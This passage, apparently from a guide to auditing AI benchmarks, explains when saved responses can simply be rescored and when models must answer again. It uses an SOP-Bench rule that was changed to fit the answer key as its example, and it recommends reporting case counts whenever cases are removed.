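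6. Rescore or rerun. If only the key or the scorer has changed, the tester can rescore the saved responses. If the rules, facts or question have changed, the models have to answer again. The second situation is easy to overlook when someone changes a rule to fit the key. After a user reported answers in SOP-Bench that did not follow one of its procedures, the maintainers rewrote the rule for choosing between penalties and left the answers as they were. Xiao and Cai found that all 200 answers match the new rule, but a model that saw the old one was solving a different problem. If the tester removes cases instead of correcting them, the published score should include the number of cases before and after.
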